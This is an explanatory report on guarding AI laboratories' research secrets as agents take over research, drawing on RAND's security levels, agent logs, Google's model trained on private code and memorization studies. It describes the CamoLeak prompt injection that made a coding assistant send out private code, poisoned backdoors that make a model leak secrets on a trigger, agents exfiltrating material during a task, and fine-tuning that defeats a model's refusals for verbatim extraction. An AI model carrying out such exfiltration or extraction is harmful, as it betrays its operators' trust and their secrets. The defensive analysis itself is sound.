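# Protecting research secrets when AI systems do the research

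## What research secrets are and how AI systems now handle them

In artificial intelligence, a research secret is unpublished know-how that would help someone else build better or cheaper AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that train the largest models (known in the field as laboratories) publish some of what they learn and keep the rest secret. Until recently, these secrets were mostly in employees' heads and in the code and documents they wrote. During 2026, AI systems took on a large share of the daily work of reading documents, writing code, running experiments and recording results. The know-how now passes through those systems, which retain some of it.

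RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, calls the algorithmic part of this know-how "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. Some apply before and during the main training run, some when a laboratory later tunes the trained model to follow instructions, and some when the finished model runs for users. The definition excludes computing hardware, raw datasets, public knowledge and the trained models themselves.

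Better methods can greatly reduce the hardware needed to train a model. From 2012 to 2023, the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues equate to a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a laboratory one year behind in methods would need about three times the computation to match its rival.

A training recipe is the clearest example of such a secret. It specifies the order of the training data, how large a correction the training software makes after each batch, which number formats to use to save memory, and what the engineers do when a run becomes unstable. Another example is a data-cleaning method, a set of rules for deciding which web pages to discard before training starts. These filtering choices can significantly change how well the model performs.

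A list of approaches that failed is also a research secret. It improves no system by itself, but it meets the wider test that RAND's researchers apply, which covers any know-how that could meaningfully speed up a third party's progress. A rival who has the list can skip the dead ends. DeepSeek's spending gives some idea of what dead ends cost. The Chinese laboratory reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two sums aren't directly comparable, since the hardware serves many projects, but the final run was clearly a small part of the total cost.

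Model weights are a different asset. They are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. A thief who copies the file has a working model at once, but only that model. A thief who copies the recipe has no model, and needs chips, data and engineers before the recipe is worth anything, but can then use it on every model it trains. Size separates the two as well. A laboratory can keep a large file of weights on a few guarded servers, whereas a good idea may fit into a sentence. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an insight as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. (The line between the two assets is a little blurred, because someone with access to the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.)

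A thief's need for engineers may also protect recipes less than it once did. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model, given a paper's code and data, can reproduce the published results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Stolen code would presumably be messier than the code behind a published paper, and an AI agent can't supply the chips a thief lacks. Still, a thief with few engineers can now get further with a stolen repository than before.

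### How much of the research AI systems do

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and calls its measurements preliminary.

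By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of achievement, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or deploy a system.

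Anthropic uses different measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the first measure uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By August, Anthropic's model, Claude, had reached that level for 26% of the company's AI research and development. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI and people collaborate. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

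About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Reports differ slightly on how fast the change came, but both show a steep rise. Mint gives a starting point of under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters report, gives 1% in March. The 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 workdays cannot be converted into each other, and each company compiled its own number.

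An outside estimate followed on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access for the assessment. Its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (quoted and discussed in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

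Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. So how a laboratory automates its research has also become a research secret. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) anticipate that public details of where in the training process a laboratory uses its models could show competitors a proprietary workflow or a use they had not thought of.

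### One experiment from question to training data

Suppose a researcher at a laboratory suspects that removing web pages that repeat one another's phrasing from a small model's training data would let the model reach the same test score with less training. The experiment is invented, but each step corresponds to work that laboratories now give to AI systems.

She types the question into a research agent, an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps with tools such as code execution, file access and search. She adds what she would tell a new colleague, that a similar filter failed in the spring, probably because it also removed legal texts. This was tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. Now it is in the agent log, the stored record of what an agent reads, writes, runs and sends. She can read the log, as can the staff who run the agent platform and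 any software that monitors the agents. Much other spoken advice is probably moving into logs in a similar way. OpenAI reports that several teams saw attendance fall in 2026 at their office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them, while agents proved good at the same troubleshooting.

The agent then searches the laboratory's files and opens three old reports, the current cleaning code and a chat thread. If it runs on her account, it can open whatever she can open; if it runs on a shared account, it may be able to open files she can't. Laboratories that take secrecy seriously apply need-to-know, the rule that a person or agent sees only the information its task requires. But the agent has to load a document's text to use it, and the log may then hold a copy. Anyone with access to the log could read such a copy, although only eight people could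 open the original report.

Between actions, the model also produces a reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer. Laboratories often hide this trace from users. A trace can reveal more than the report it draws on, because it may contain both the finding and the reason it matters for the next experiment.

The model doing this work may be an internal model, which the laboratory uses itself but has not released to the public, or it may be a public one. Charnock and colleagues deliberately use a wider category that includes any model performing privileged tasks inside a laboratory, such as AI research, evaluation or the generation of training data, even if the public can use the same model. The wider category makes sense for secrecy because a public model that reads confidential files during a task handles the same secrets as an internal one.

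Next the agent writes the new filter and saves it in the code repository, where other engineers, other agents and the automatic test systems can read it. A colleague is supposed to review it, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the growing volume of generated code has made human review the bottleneck at Anthropic. A laboratory in that position accumulates code that few people have read closely, even though many have access to it. If an agent has pasted a sensitive setting into a comment, it may go unnoticed for some time.

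The agent runs forty trials on the computing cluster. Each leaves behind its settings, samples of the filtered data, a training curve and perhaps a small set of trial weights. The infrastructure team can see most of this, and if the laboratory rents its machines, some of it is stored on the provider's equipment. Thirty-six of the trials fail. Because the system records every run, it creates a written list of failed approaches even if nobody meant to compile one.

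When the trials end, the agent writes a report for the researcher and a few notes for itself, such as "threshold above 0.8 removes too much legal text; do not retry". It saves the notes in its memory, a set of files that it can open in later sessions. If several agents share a memory, an agent on an unrelated project can read these notes the next day. Sharing memory saves time, which is the reason to do it, but the researcher who ran the experiment may not know which agents have read her result.

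Monitoring also gives more people and systems access to research secrets. Mint reports that at Anthropic an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect. A separate system reviews the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review; people see about 50 of the most urgent. These checks are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, and they work better on complete records. This puts safety staff at odds with security staff, because a complete record of a research session is also a good copy of the research.

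Finally, the laboratory may use the results to help train its next internal model. It can apply the new filter to the training data, so that the next model benefits from the secret without receiving a description of it. Or it can include the reports, code and logs in the training data, perhaps to make the model a better researcher. This risks memorization, in which a model retains training text in a form it can reproduce. Anyone who can query the model could then attempt extraction, which means getting it to output text or facts from its training data. The access list on the original report doesn't prevent this, because the person querying the model never opens the report.

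### The five places where a secret can lie

People still hold research secrets when AI systems do the research. A researcher knows why she asked the question and which of the four successful trials she trusts. RAND's workshop participants rated human intelligence threats, such as an outsider drawing an employee into conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. This is one reason RAND's five security levels cover much more than computer defences.

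The most familiar written secrets are documents and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include communications and experimental systems, so the chat thread and the forty sets of trial settings count as well as the reports. A laboratory can at least attach a list of permitted readers to each of these, and many organisations already do so for sensitive files.

Agent logs and memory hold copies of those documents, along with the prompts, failed attempts and reasoning traces that an ordinary report leaves out. A rival that stole the final report would learn the result, but with the log it could also learn how the result was reached, including the thirty-six approaches that failed.

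Model weights can contain secrets as memorized text or as traces of the methods that produced the weights. Deleting a file after training does not remove what the model learned from it, and nobody can tell which secrets a model contains just by reading its weights.

The fifth place is suppliers' systems, where the laboratory has the least direct control. Cloud hosts, outside coding tools, contractors and messaging services may store or process research material on another company's machines. Anthropic built its automation index partly from staff messages on Slack, which Salesforce owns, so Salesforce holds some of the written record of how Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research.

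## RAND's security levels for algorithmic insights

How closely a laboratory should guard its research secrets depends on who might try to take them. Measures that stop a hobbyist won't stop a foreign intelligence service, and measures strong enough to do so may badly slow the research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 20 July 2026) sets out what a laboratory would probably have to do to protect a given insight against a given class of attacker.

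The new report takes its structure from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) released two years earlier. *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to attack a laboratory, five classes of attacker and five levels of defence. The new report keeps all 38 attacks and adds six that matter more for ideas than for files, for a total of 44 in nine categories. In the six new attacks, an attacker might draw an employee into conversation, approach a former employee, read a screen over someone's shoulder, watch a building from outside, plant a microphone inside it, or poison training data so that a model leaks later.

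RAND based the levels on expert opinion. Twenty specialists contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing. They answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could counter it. RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' apparent strength with the defences' to check whether any level was too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature for real cases, and showed a draft to participants and to attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

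So the levels reflect what informed people believed would work. Nobody has compared laboratories at different levels to see which lost fewer secrets. Readers also can't see how much the experts agreed on each attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject.

### Who the attackers are

RAND defines each class of attacker by the largest operation it could mount. For each class, an insight security level (ISL) with the same number sets out measures that should withstand those attackers.

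| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
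| ISL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| ISL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The insider in the ISL3 row has far less money than a ten-person criminal team but starts with access to the secrets. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The most capable states can run more than 100 ISL4-level operations a year, but only a handful at ISL5.

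RAND is less confident about ISL5, the top of its scale, than about ISL4. It says a system at ISL4 can "likely" stop most of the operations it faces, but only that someone could plausibly claim the same of a system at ISL5.

AI is also changing what a person with $1,000 can do. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity, with its capabilities in that field doubling every five months. RAND's definitions would still apply, because they classify an operation by how capable it is, and an amateur with a good enough agent would count as a stronger attacker. But a laboratory that chose its security level in 2025 based on who might attack it would need to reassess those threats.

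### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

From its second level upwards, the 2024 framework requires weights to stay on servers and never reach a laptop. This rule removes whole categories of attack. A similar rule is impractical for insights because researchers have to read, discuss and write code with them.

RAND names four properties that determine how exposed an insight is. Size is the most obvious, since a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences is easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory can't assume that its most important ideas are large enough to be hard to steal.

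An insight is harder to protect when more people need access to it. A small team may be able to keep a secret that only it uses, but a technique that goes into every training run has to reach many engineers and infrastructure staff. The same recipe may also exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a thief can break into the repository, steal the document or persuade a developer to reveal it. This is why RAND doesn't assign particular controls to particular kinds of insight. Outsiders can also observe some insights in the finished product. Rivals could easily see that reasoning models existed and work out the general approach, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

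A thief gains more from an insight that works across many kinds of model. The gain is smaller if others will soon discover the insight independently, and some advantages last only weeks.

The workshop's experts gave human intelligence threats the highest priority. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. A skilled questioner at a conference reception can steer a friendly technical conversation towards those details without asking for anything obviously confidential. Former employees are a particular difficulty because they may not recognise that something they know is proprietary, and a company cannot make them forget it.

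Three of the participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, which may have biased the discussion slightly. Still, the report describes overwhelming agreement on the point, and some outside evidence supports one simple version of the threat. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired hackers tried to collect sensitive information only by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took under 15 minutes. These companies weren't AI laboratories, and seeing a confidential page is easier than knowing how to use it, but a few lines of code on a screen may be enough for an AI researcher at a rival company.

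The experts thought even an amateur could carry out several of the attacks, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so laboratories would gain a good deal from the routine measures in ISL1 and ISL2, such as encrypting disks and promptly removing access when someone leaves.

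### One request at five levels

The framework's main idea is the compartment, a set of information with its own list of people and systems allowed to see it. Compartments limit how much any one theft can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how they work by following one request through an imaginary company called FrontierOrg.

FrontierOrg's training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with much less computation than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on a separate team that chooses training data. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data to decide what data to collect next. At ISL1, which is ordinary security, she can open the training team's repository and read the whole recipe. Anyone who steals an employee's password can do the same.

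At ISL2, Chen has no default access to that repository. She asks her manager, who asks the training team's lead. The lead sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Someone who breaks into Chen's account now gets the summary and her own team's files, but no recipe. This process causes a short delay and relies partly on the two managers' judgement, since no software stops the lead from sending everything.

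At ISL3, the company gives the compartments codenames, ALPINE for the training process and SUMMIT for data curation, and employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each one they enter. The owner of ALPINE must authorise any sharing of its information with SUMMIT. A researcher with ALPINE access then writes a summary that omits the techniques and settings, and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because this is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT. Such alerts mainly help detect an insider who collects a little from every compartment, because the pattern of requests reveals the collection.

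ISL3 also bars researchers from using their own devices or USB drives for insight work, and it restricts screenshots and copying to the clipboard. RAND considers all this achievable for an ordinary company, and compares it with what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

At ISL4, two people from ALPINE must approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark so that investigators can trace it if it turns up at a competitor. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and a guarded transfer system re-encrypts the summary when it moves between compartments. When Chen writes a document that draws on the summary, her computer's operating system labels that document and restricts where she can send it.

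RAND says that an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server would then learn nothing about ALPINE, which is slightly too strong because Chen's summary is on those servers. This protection would intrude on staff members' private lives. They would need approval for foreign travel, and they would have to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure and be screened when leaving secure areas. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations.

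One ISL4 measure, the canary trap, could harm the research directly. Security staff may plant slightly altered training recipes to see which version leaks, and a colleague or agent that unknowingly uses one could waste an experiment.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes to administrators who may see its origin and destination but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary in a shielded building, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry it on a removable drive to a handover point, and staff wipe the drive afterwards. The compartments share no network, staff or suppliers, so an attacker has to mount a separate operation against each one.

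ISL5 allows no remote work on insights, and some staff might have to live on site. Only people cleared by a single country could access the most sensitive insights, which would exclude many foreign researchers. A person could belong to only one of the top compartments at a time, although RAND acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

From ISL2 onwards, Chen receives an answer written by someone who may not understand her problem. If the summary leaves out the detail she needs, she has to go through the procedure again, and at ISL5 that could take so long that her team guesses instead. RAND describes such restrictions carefully but doesn't estimate how much research would be lost because of them.

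### The dispute over cost

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, on the need for compartments, and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about expensive measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against a hostile state.

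Measures that would hurt productivity and company culture were also highly controversial. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular organisation's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

RAND leaves each laboratory to decide which level its insights need. A laboratory might reasonably hold its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also take no position on which insights to protect and which to publish, and they don't rank the measures within a level. This restraint is sensible for outsiders who haven't seen the secrets, but it omits the decision that a research director would probably find hardest, because the four properties describe how an insight might leak and don't convert into a level.

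In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) had already gone much further, arguing that the United States should treat its leading laboratories as strategic national assets. He pointed out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. He describes opponents as arguing that companies already have strong reasons to behave responsibly, and that export controls can slow China while American firms innovate.

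RAND uses the argument about time but does not adopt its conclusion. It advises any laboratory that might one day need the higher levels to start early on buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, because none of these can be arranged quickly.

Two publications from August 2026 give a better idea of the work involved, though both mainly concern trained models. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the third level for weights into 262 controls, which the researchers think a laboratory could put in place within six to twelve months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes fifth-level data centers in which certain links carry data in only one direction. The design aims to protect algorithms as well as weights, and RAND believes it can be built now with proven technology. However, it depends on limited connectivity and fixed software,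 which may suit a finished model answering questions for a government but not research, where code changes constantly.

### When the leak runs through an AI tool

Nobody in Dr. Chen's story uses an AI system. In a real laboratory, she would probably ask one before asking her manager, and several of the attacks RAND lists begin with an employee consulting an AI system.

A coding assistant is often more useful if it can search the company's whole codebase or has been trained on it. But it may then have access to more code than the person using it. Suppose Chen asks such an assistant to help her compare two data mixtures. It could complete her code with a function from the training team's repository, including the team's settings. Chen has broken no rule and may not realise where the function came from. An attacker who gets into her account can ask the assistant for more of the training team's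 code.

RAND's main example is CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant. An attacker could feed the assistant malicious instructions that made it send out source code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. This shows that an assistant can leak secrets to an outsider, but it is weaker evidence for less noticeable leaks between colleagues, of which RAND gives no documented case.

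Security staff at leading AI companies also worry about a slower attack, in which someone plants material in a model's training data. The model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase, date or situation, then copies secrets to a less protected place or hides them in its answers. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments showed that part of this is possible. Researchers deliberately trained models to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Those models did not smuggle out any secrets, however, and a real attacker would also have to get the poisoned material into the training data.

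Most of the framework's measures control who can read a file, which doesn't help if the data the laboratory chose to train on includes a harmful file. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, poisoned data requires filtering, which neither access controls nor encryption provides.

At ISL4, RAND bars developers who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that run on another company's servers. The rule keeps code from reaching an outside supplier, but it doesn't cover an assistant that a laboratory runs on its own machines, as the big AI laboratories are unusually well placed to do. Such an assistant could still give a user information from any compartment unless the laboratory restricts what it can read for each user.

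The framework fits human staff better than agents in other ways too. An agent can't sign a confidentiality agreement or take a compulsory holiday so that a colleague can notice irregularities in its work. Some measures do carry over, such as permissions that expire after a task, logs of transfers between compartments, and software that learns an account's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. (How to enforce such limits on agents in practice is a separate technical problem.)

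This is harder to do with many agents. Chen's single request at ISL4 takes the time of at least two people. With 30,000 agents running at once, as at Anthropic, people could not write a summary each time an agent needed something from another compartment. Agents would have to write many of the summaries, and someone would have to trust an agent that had read the full recipe to leave out the right parts.

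This is probably partly because the experts met about nine months before Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply. The researchers were aware of the problem, since their categories for the experts' comments included "misaligned AI exfiltration" and "agentic-based attacks", but neither became one of the 44 attacks. The closest entry, leakage from code assistants, covers a tool that reveals too much to a user. It doesn't cover an agent that sends material out of the company during a task, with no attacker involved.

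RAND directly addresses secrets that enter a model through training. At ISL2, a laboratory should not feed its most sensitive insights indiscriminately into models whose outputs outsiders can see. Someone must review each such use for risk, the model must stay inside the same security boundary as the insights, and its answers must not meaningfully increase the chance of a leak beyond that boundary.

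It is hard to decide where the boundary should lie. If it surrounds the whole company, a model trained on every team's reports might give Chen the full recipe without the knowledge of the team lead who would otherwise have sent her a summary. At ISL3 and above, the boundary would presumably have to shrink to a single compartment, but RAND adds no stricter training rule at those levels. The reviewer also has to judge how much of its training text a model is likely to reveal, and RAND offers no way to measure that.

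## Recovering training text from models trained on private code

By early 2024, Google had trained a language model on its own engineering records. Langley (2024) used internal documents to describe the model, called Goose, in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose' to help employees write*. Goose was descended from the company's Gemini models, and only employees could use it. It could answer questions about Google's own technologies, write code with internal tools and edit code in response to plain-English instructions. Google planned to make it the first general-purpose language model that staff could use for internal coding.

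Little else about Goose is public. It could take in 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. According to one document, its training covered "the sum total of 25 years of engineering expertise at Google". That sounds like publicity aimed at staff, and it doesn't identify the repositories or files. Google did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

Goose has since been renamed. *Google Mandates Use of Internal AI Models for Coding Tasks* (Sharma, 2025) reported that engineers now had to use in-house tools, including "Gemini for Google—formerly known as Goose", unless management approved an outside one. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, or GfG, much more fully. That paper doesn't mention Goose, so the link between the two depends on Sharma's report. The version it tested also builds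 on a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's engineers trained GfG on about a trillion tokens of private material, only part of which is finished code. The code-review records show a piece of code, a reviewer's objection and the corrected code. Snapshots from the editing software show what a developer changed between a failed build and a successful one. The material also includes design documents, questions and answers between colleagues, traces from running services, and timelines of what engineers searched for and read. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* describes similar logs that also record how developers fix code after pasting it. Much of this was tacit knowledge until the tools recorded it.

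Most of the material comes from ordinary software engineering, and Kini and colleagues don't say whether it includes the code that trains Gemini. Their account also covers only records of human work, not the output of AI agents. GfG is therefore good evidence that a laboratory's parent company will put private know-how into a model's weights, but weaker evidence that this know-how includes AI research secrets.

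The engineers took a finished Gemini model and continued training it on the private data. The resulting model worked well on internal tasks but lost much of its general ability, and its score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. They then started from an earlier point in Gemini's training and mixed some of the original data back in, which raised the score to 12.0%. They rejected a less compute-intensive technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights because it could not absorb so much material. Adjusting all the weights gives the model enough capacity to learn Google's habits, and probably also to store passages of its code. Kini and colleagues report no test of how much private text GfG can reproduce.

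Google had a strong practical reason to do this. In September 2025, it randomly assigned 29,000 developers to GfG or ordinary Gemini without telling them which they had, and analysed seven working days of use. Developers using GfG needed 23% fewer iterations, and about 17% more of the code they accepted remained in their final submissions. Some developers in the control group looked for ways around the experiment to get GfG back.

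Google was planning more models of this kind in April 2026, according to a report by The Information that several other outlets summarised. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) repeats the claim that Google can't release models trained on its private codebase. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributes this to the trade secrets such models contain, while The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* attributes it to the differences between Google's code and public code. All three articles depend on the same unnamed sources, but heise online's explanation is the relevant one here because it implies that Google regards the weights themselves as confidential.

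### When a passage counts as extractable

Under RAND's rule on training data, a reviewer judges how likely a model is to reveal what it learned. The reviewer can use extraction tests to answer at least part of that question.

To test whether training text can be recovered from a model, someone splits a passage from the training data into an opening and a remainder. The passage is extractable if the model, given the opening, produces the remainder word for word. In the strictest version, the model always outputs the most probable next token, so each opening has only one continuation and the passage is either extractable or not.

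Most systems instead choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same opening can lead to different answers. The chance of getting the exact remainder in one attempt, p, is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

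1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001. The chance that n attempts all fail is then 0.999^n, which equals one half when n is ln 0.5 / ln 0.999. An attacker therefore needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. A short program could make 693 attempts quickly if nothing limits the number of queries.

The strict test can miss such a passage altogether. For example, a model might reproduce a configuration file perfectly except in two places, where a wrong number is most likely and the right one has a probability of about 3%. The strict test would always miss this file, even though p is about 0.001. A reviewer who runs each opening once would probably clear it.

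The formula leaves out the difficulty of recognizing the right answer. A researcher testing a model on a novel can compare each answer with the book, but a thief looking for an unknown training recipe has 693 candidates and nothing to check them against. If the right answer is also the most common one, the thief can find it by counting repeats. Otherwise, the thief may have to train small models with several of the candidates, which takes time and chips.

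Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduced more training text when the models were larger, when the text appeared more often in the training data, and when the tester supplied a longer opening. Each relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in one of these factors added a roughly constant amount to the share of text a tester could extract. The results were less consistent across different families of model. Those models are small by current standards, so the exact rates are of historical interest, but Carlini and colleagues expected the problem to worsen with scale unless developers took active measures.

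### Verbatim recall after fine-tuning

Later experiments recovered far more text, and from commercial models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. All three models normally refuse to recite long passages. The researchers removed that restraint by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning as an ordinary service.

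The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a plot summary of each one. They then fine-tuned the models to turn a summary back into the original passage. For the test, they used summaries of different books, which the fine-tuning had not included, and collected 100 answers to each. The prompt contained no passage from the book, so this was a harder test than giving the model an opening. (At a p of 0.001, 100 attempts succeed less than 10% of the time, so more attempts would presumably have recovered more.)

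The main measure is the share of a book's words that appear in matching runs of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7% and never produced a matching run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models averaged about 49% on books by other authors. The longest runs exceeded 460 words.

These averages overstate how fluent typical recall was. In the tests on other authors, more than three quarters of the matching words came from runs of five to nine words, and under 6% came from runs of 50 or more. A few famous books account for the most alarming results. For example, GPT-4o reproduced about 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

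Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels could not have taught the models the text of *Coraline*. To find out what it did instead, Liu and colleagues replaced his novels with Virginia Woolf's, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the models' original training data. Recall of *The Handmaid's Tale* was about the same. When they used machine-written stories that the models had not seen, the models produced almost no long verbatim passages. The best explanation is that fine-tuning on familiar text restores the models' ability to reproduce other text already stored in their weights.

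The models often recited a different part of the book from the one the prompt summarized. For GPT-4o, about 40% of recited passages longer than 20 words came from a different excerpt, usually one with a similar theme. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt. A user can therefore receive stored text without asking for it.

In *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, Tishler (2026), a trade-secret lawyer, applies these findings to business documents. She argues that companies may be wrong to rely on suppliers' assurances that models don't store data. She sees no reason why confidential text would behave differently from novels, and worries that a firm fine-tuning a commercial model on its own files could cause the model to output another firm's secrets.

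In Liu and colleagues' experiment, recall rose strongly with a book's popularity (the rank correlation was 0.70), probably because popular books appear many times on the web. This is a fairly good reason to think that a confidential memo that entered the training data once is much less likely to be recoverable word for word. Tishler's warning applies better to text that a company has copied widely.

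### From published novels to private code

Inside a laboratory, some of the most sensitive text is also the most repeated. A training recipe may appear in the settings of every run that uses it, in the failed trials that led to it and in each engineer's working copy. Google's method of preparing data adds more repetition, because a much-edited file can appear in the training data once as finished code, again in its versions before and after each review, and several more times as editing snapshots. Carlini and colleagues' result on repetition suggests that such a file is more likely to be recovered from the model than one that nobody edits.

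Google also trains GfG in ways that resemble an extraction test. For code completion, engineers remove the middle of a file and train the model to restore it from the text on either side. The training data also puts each file's path before its text, so a person who knows only the path has a plausible start for a prompt. Other examples pair a description of a change with the change itself, much as Liu and colleagues paired summaries with passages. When the model learns to edit code, it is scored only on the words the developer changed, which may be the secret if the developer has just corrected an important setting.

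None of this proves that GfG would reveal the setting. Published work on models for private code is mostly about whether they help programmers. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) customised models for two private enterprise repositories and measured how well they completed the code. Unlike fiction, code also has many standard patterns, so a matching line may be one that any competent model would write.

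An accidental leak is easy to imagine. RAND gives the example of a coding assistant that reveals another team's work. That assistant may have searched the team's repository, but a model trained on the repository could reveal the work without searching, and the repository's access log would have no record of it.

Length matters less for research secrets than for copyright. A court may care whether a model can reproduce a chapter, but a competitor may need only a filtering threshold or the point in a training run at which to change the data. Such a secret may be three tokens long. If the model has a one-half chance of getting each token right, the probability p of producing all three is 0.125, and six attempts give a 55% chance of success. Liu and colleagues' measure would miss this secret because it ignores matches under five words. A laboratory could therefore measure almost no verbatim recall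 in a model that reveals the laboratory's settings. The model might also infer secrets without quoting anything.

Shorter secrets are harder for an attacker to recover, because a wrong but plausible threshold, for example, looks exactly like the right one. An outsider who already has three candidate values could use the model to choose between them, but one with no candidates would learn less.

Access is the biggest difference between the experiment and an attack on an internal model. Anyone could pay to fine-tune the commercial models Liu and colleagues used, but outsiders can't query GfG. They would need an employee's help, a stolen account or a copy of the weights. An account might limit how many questions they could ask, but with the weights they could make as many attempts as they liked and fine-tune the model first.

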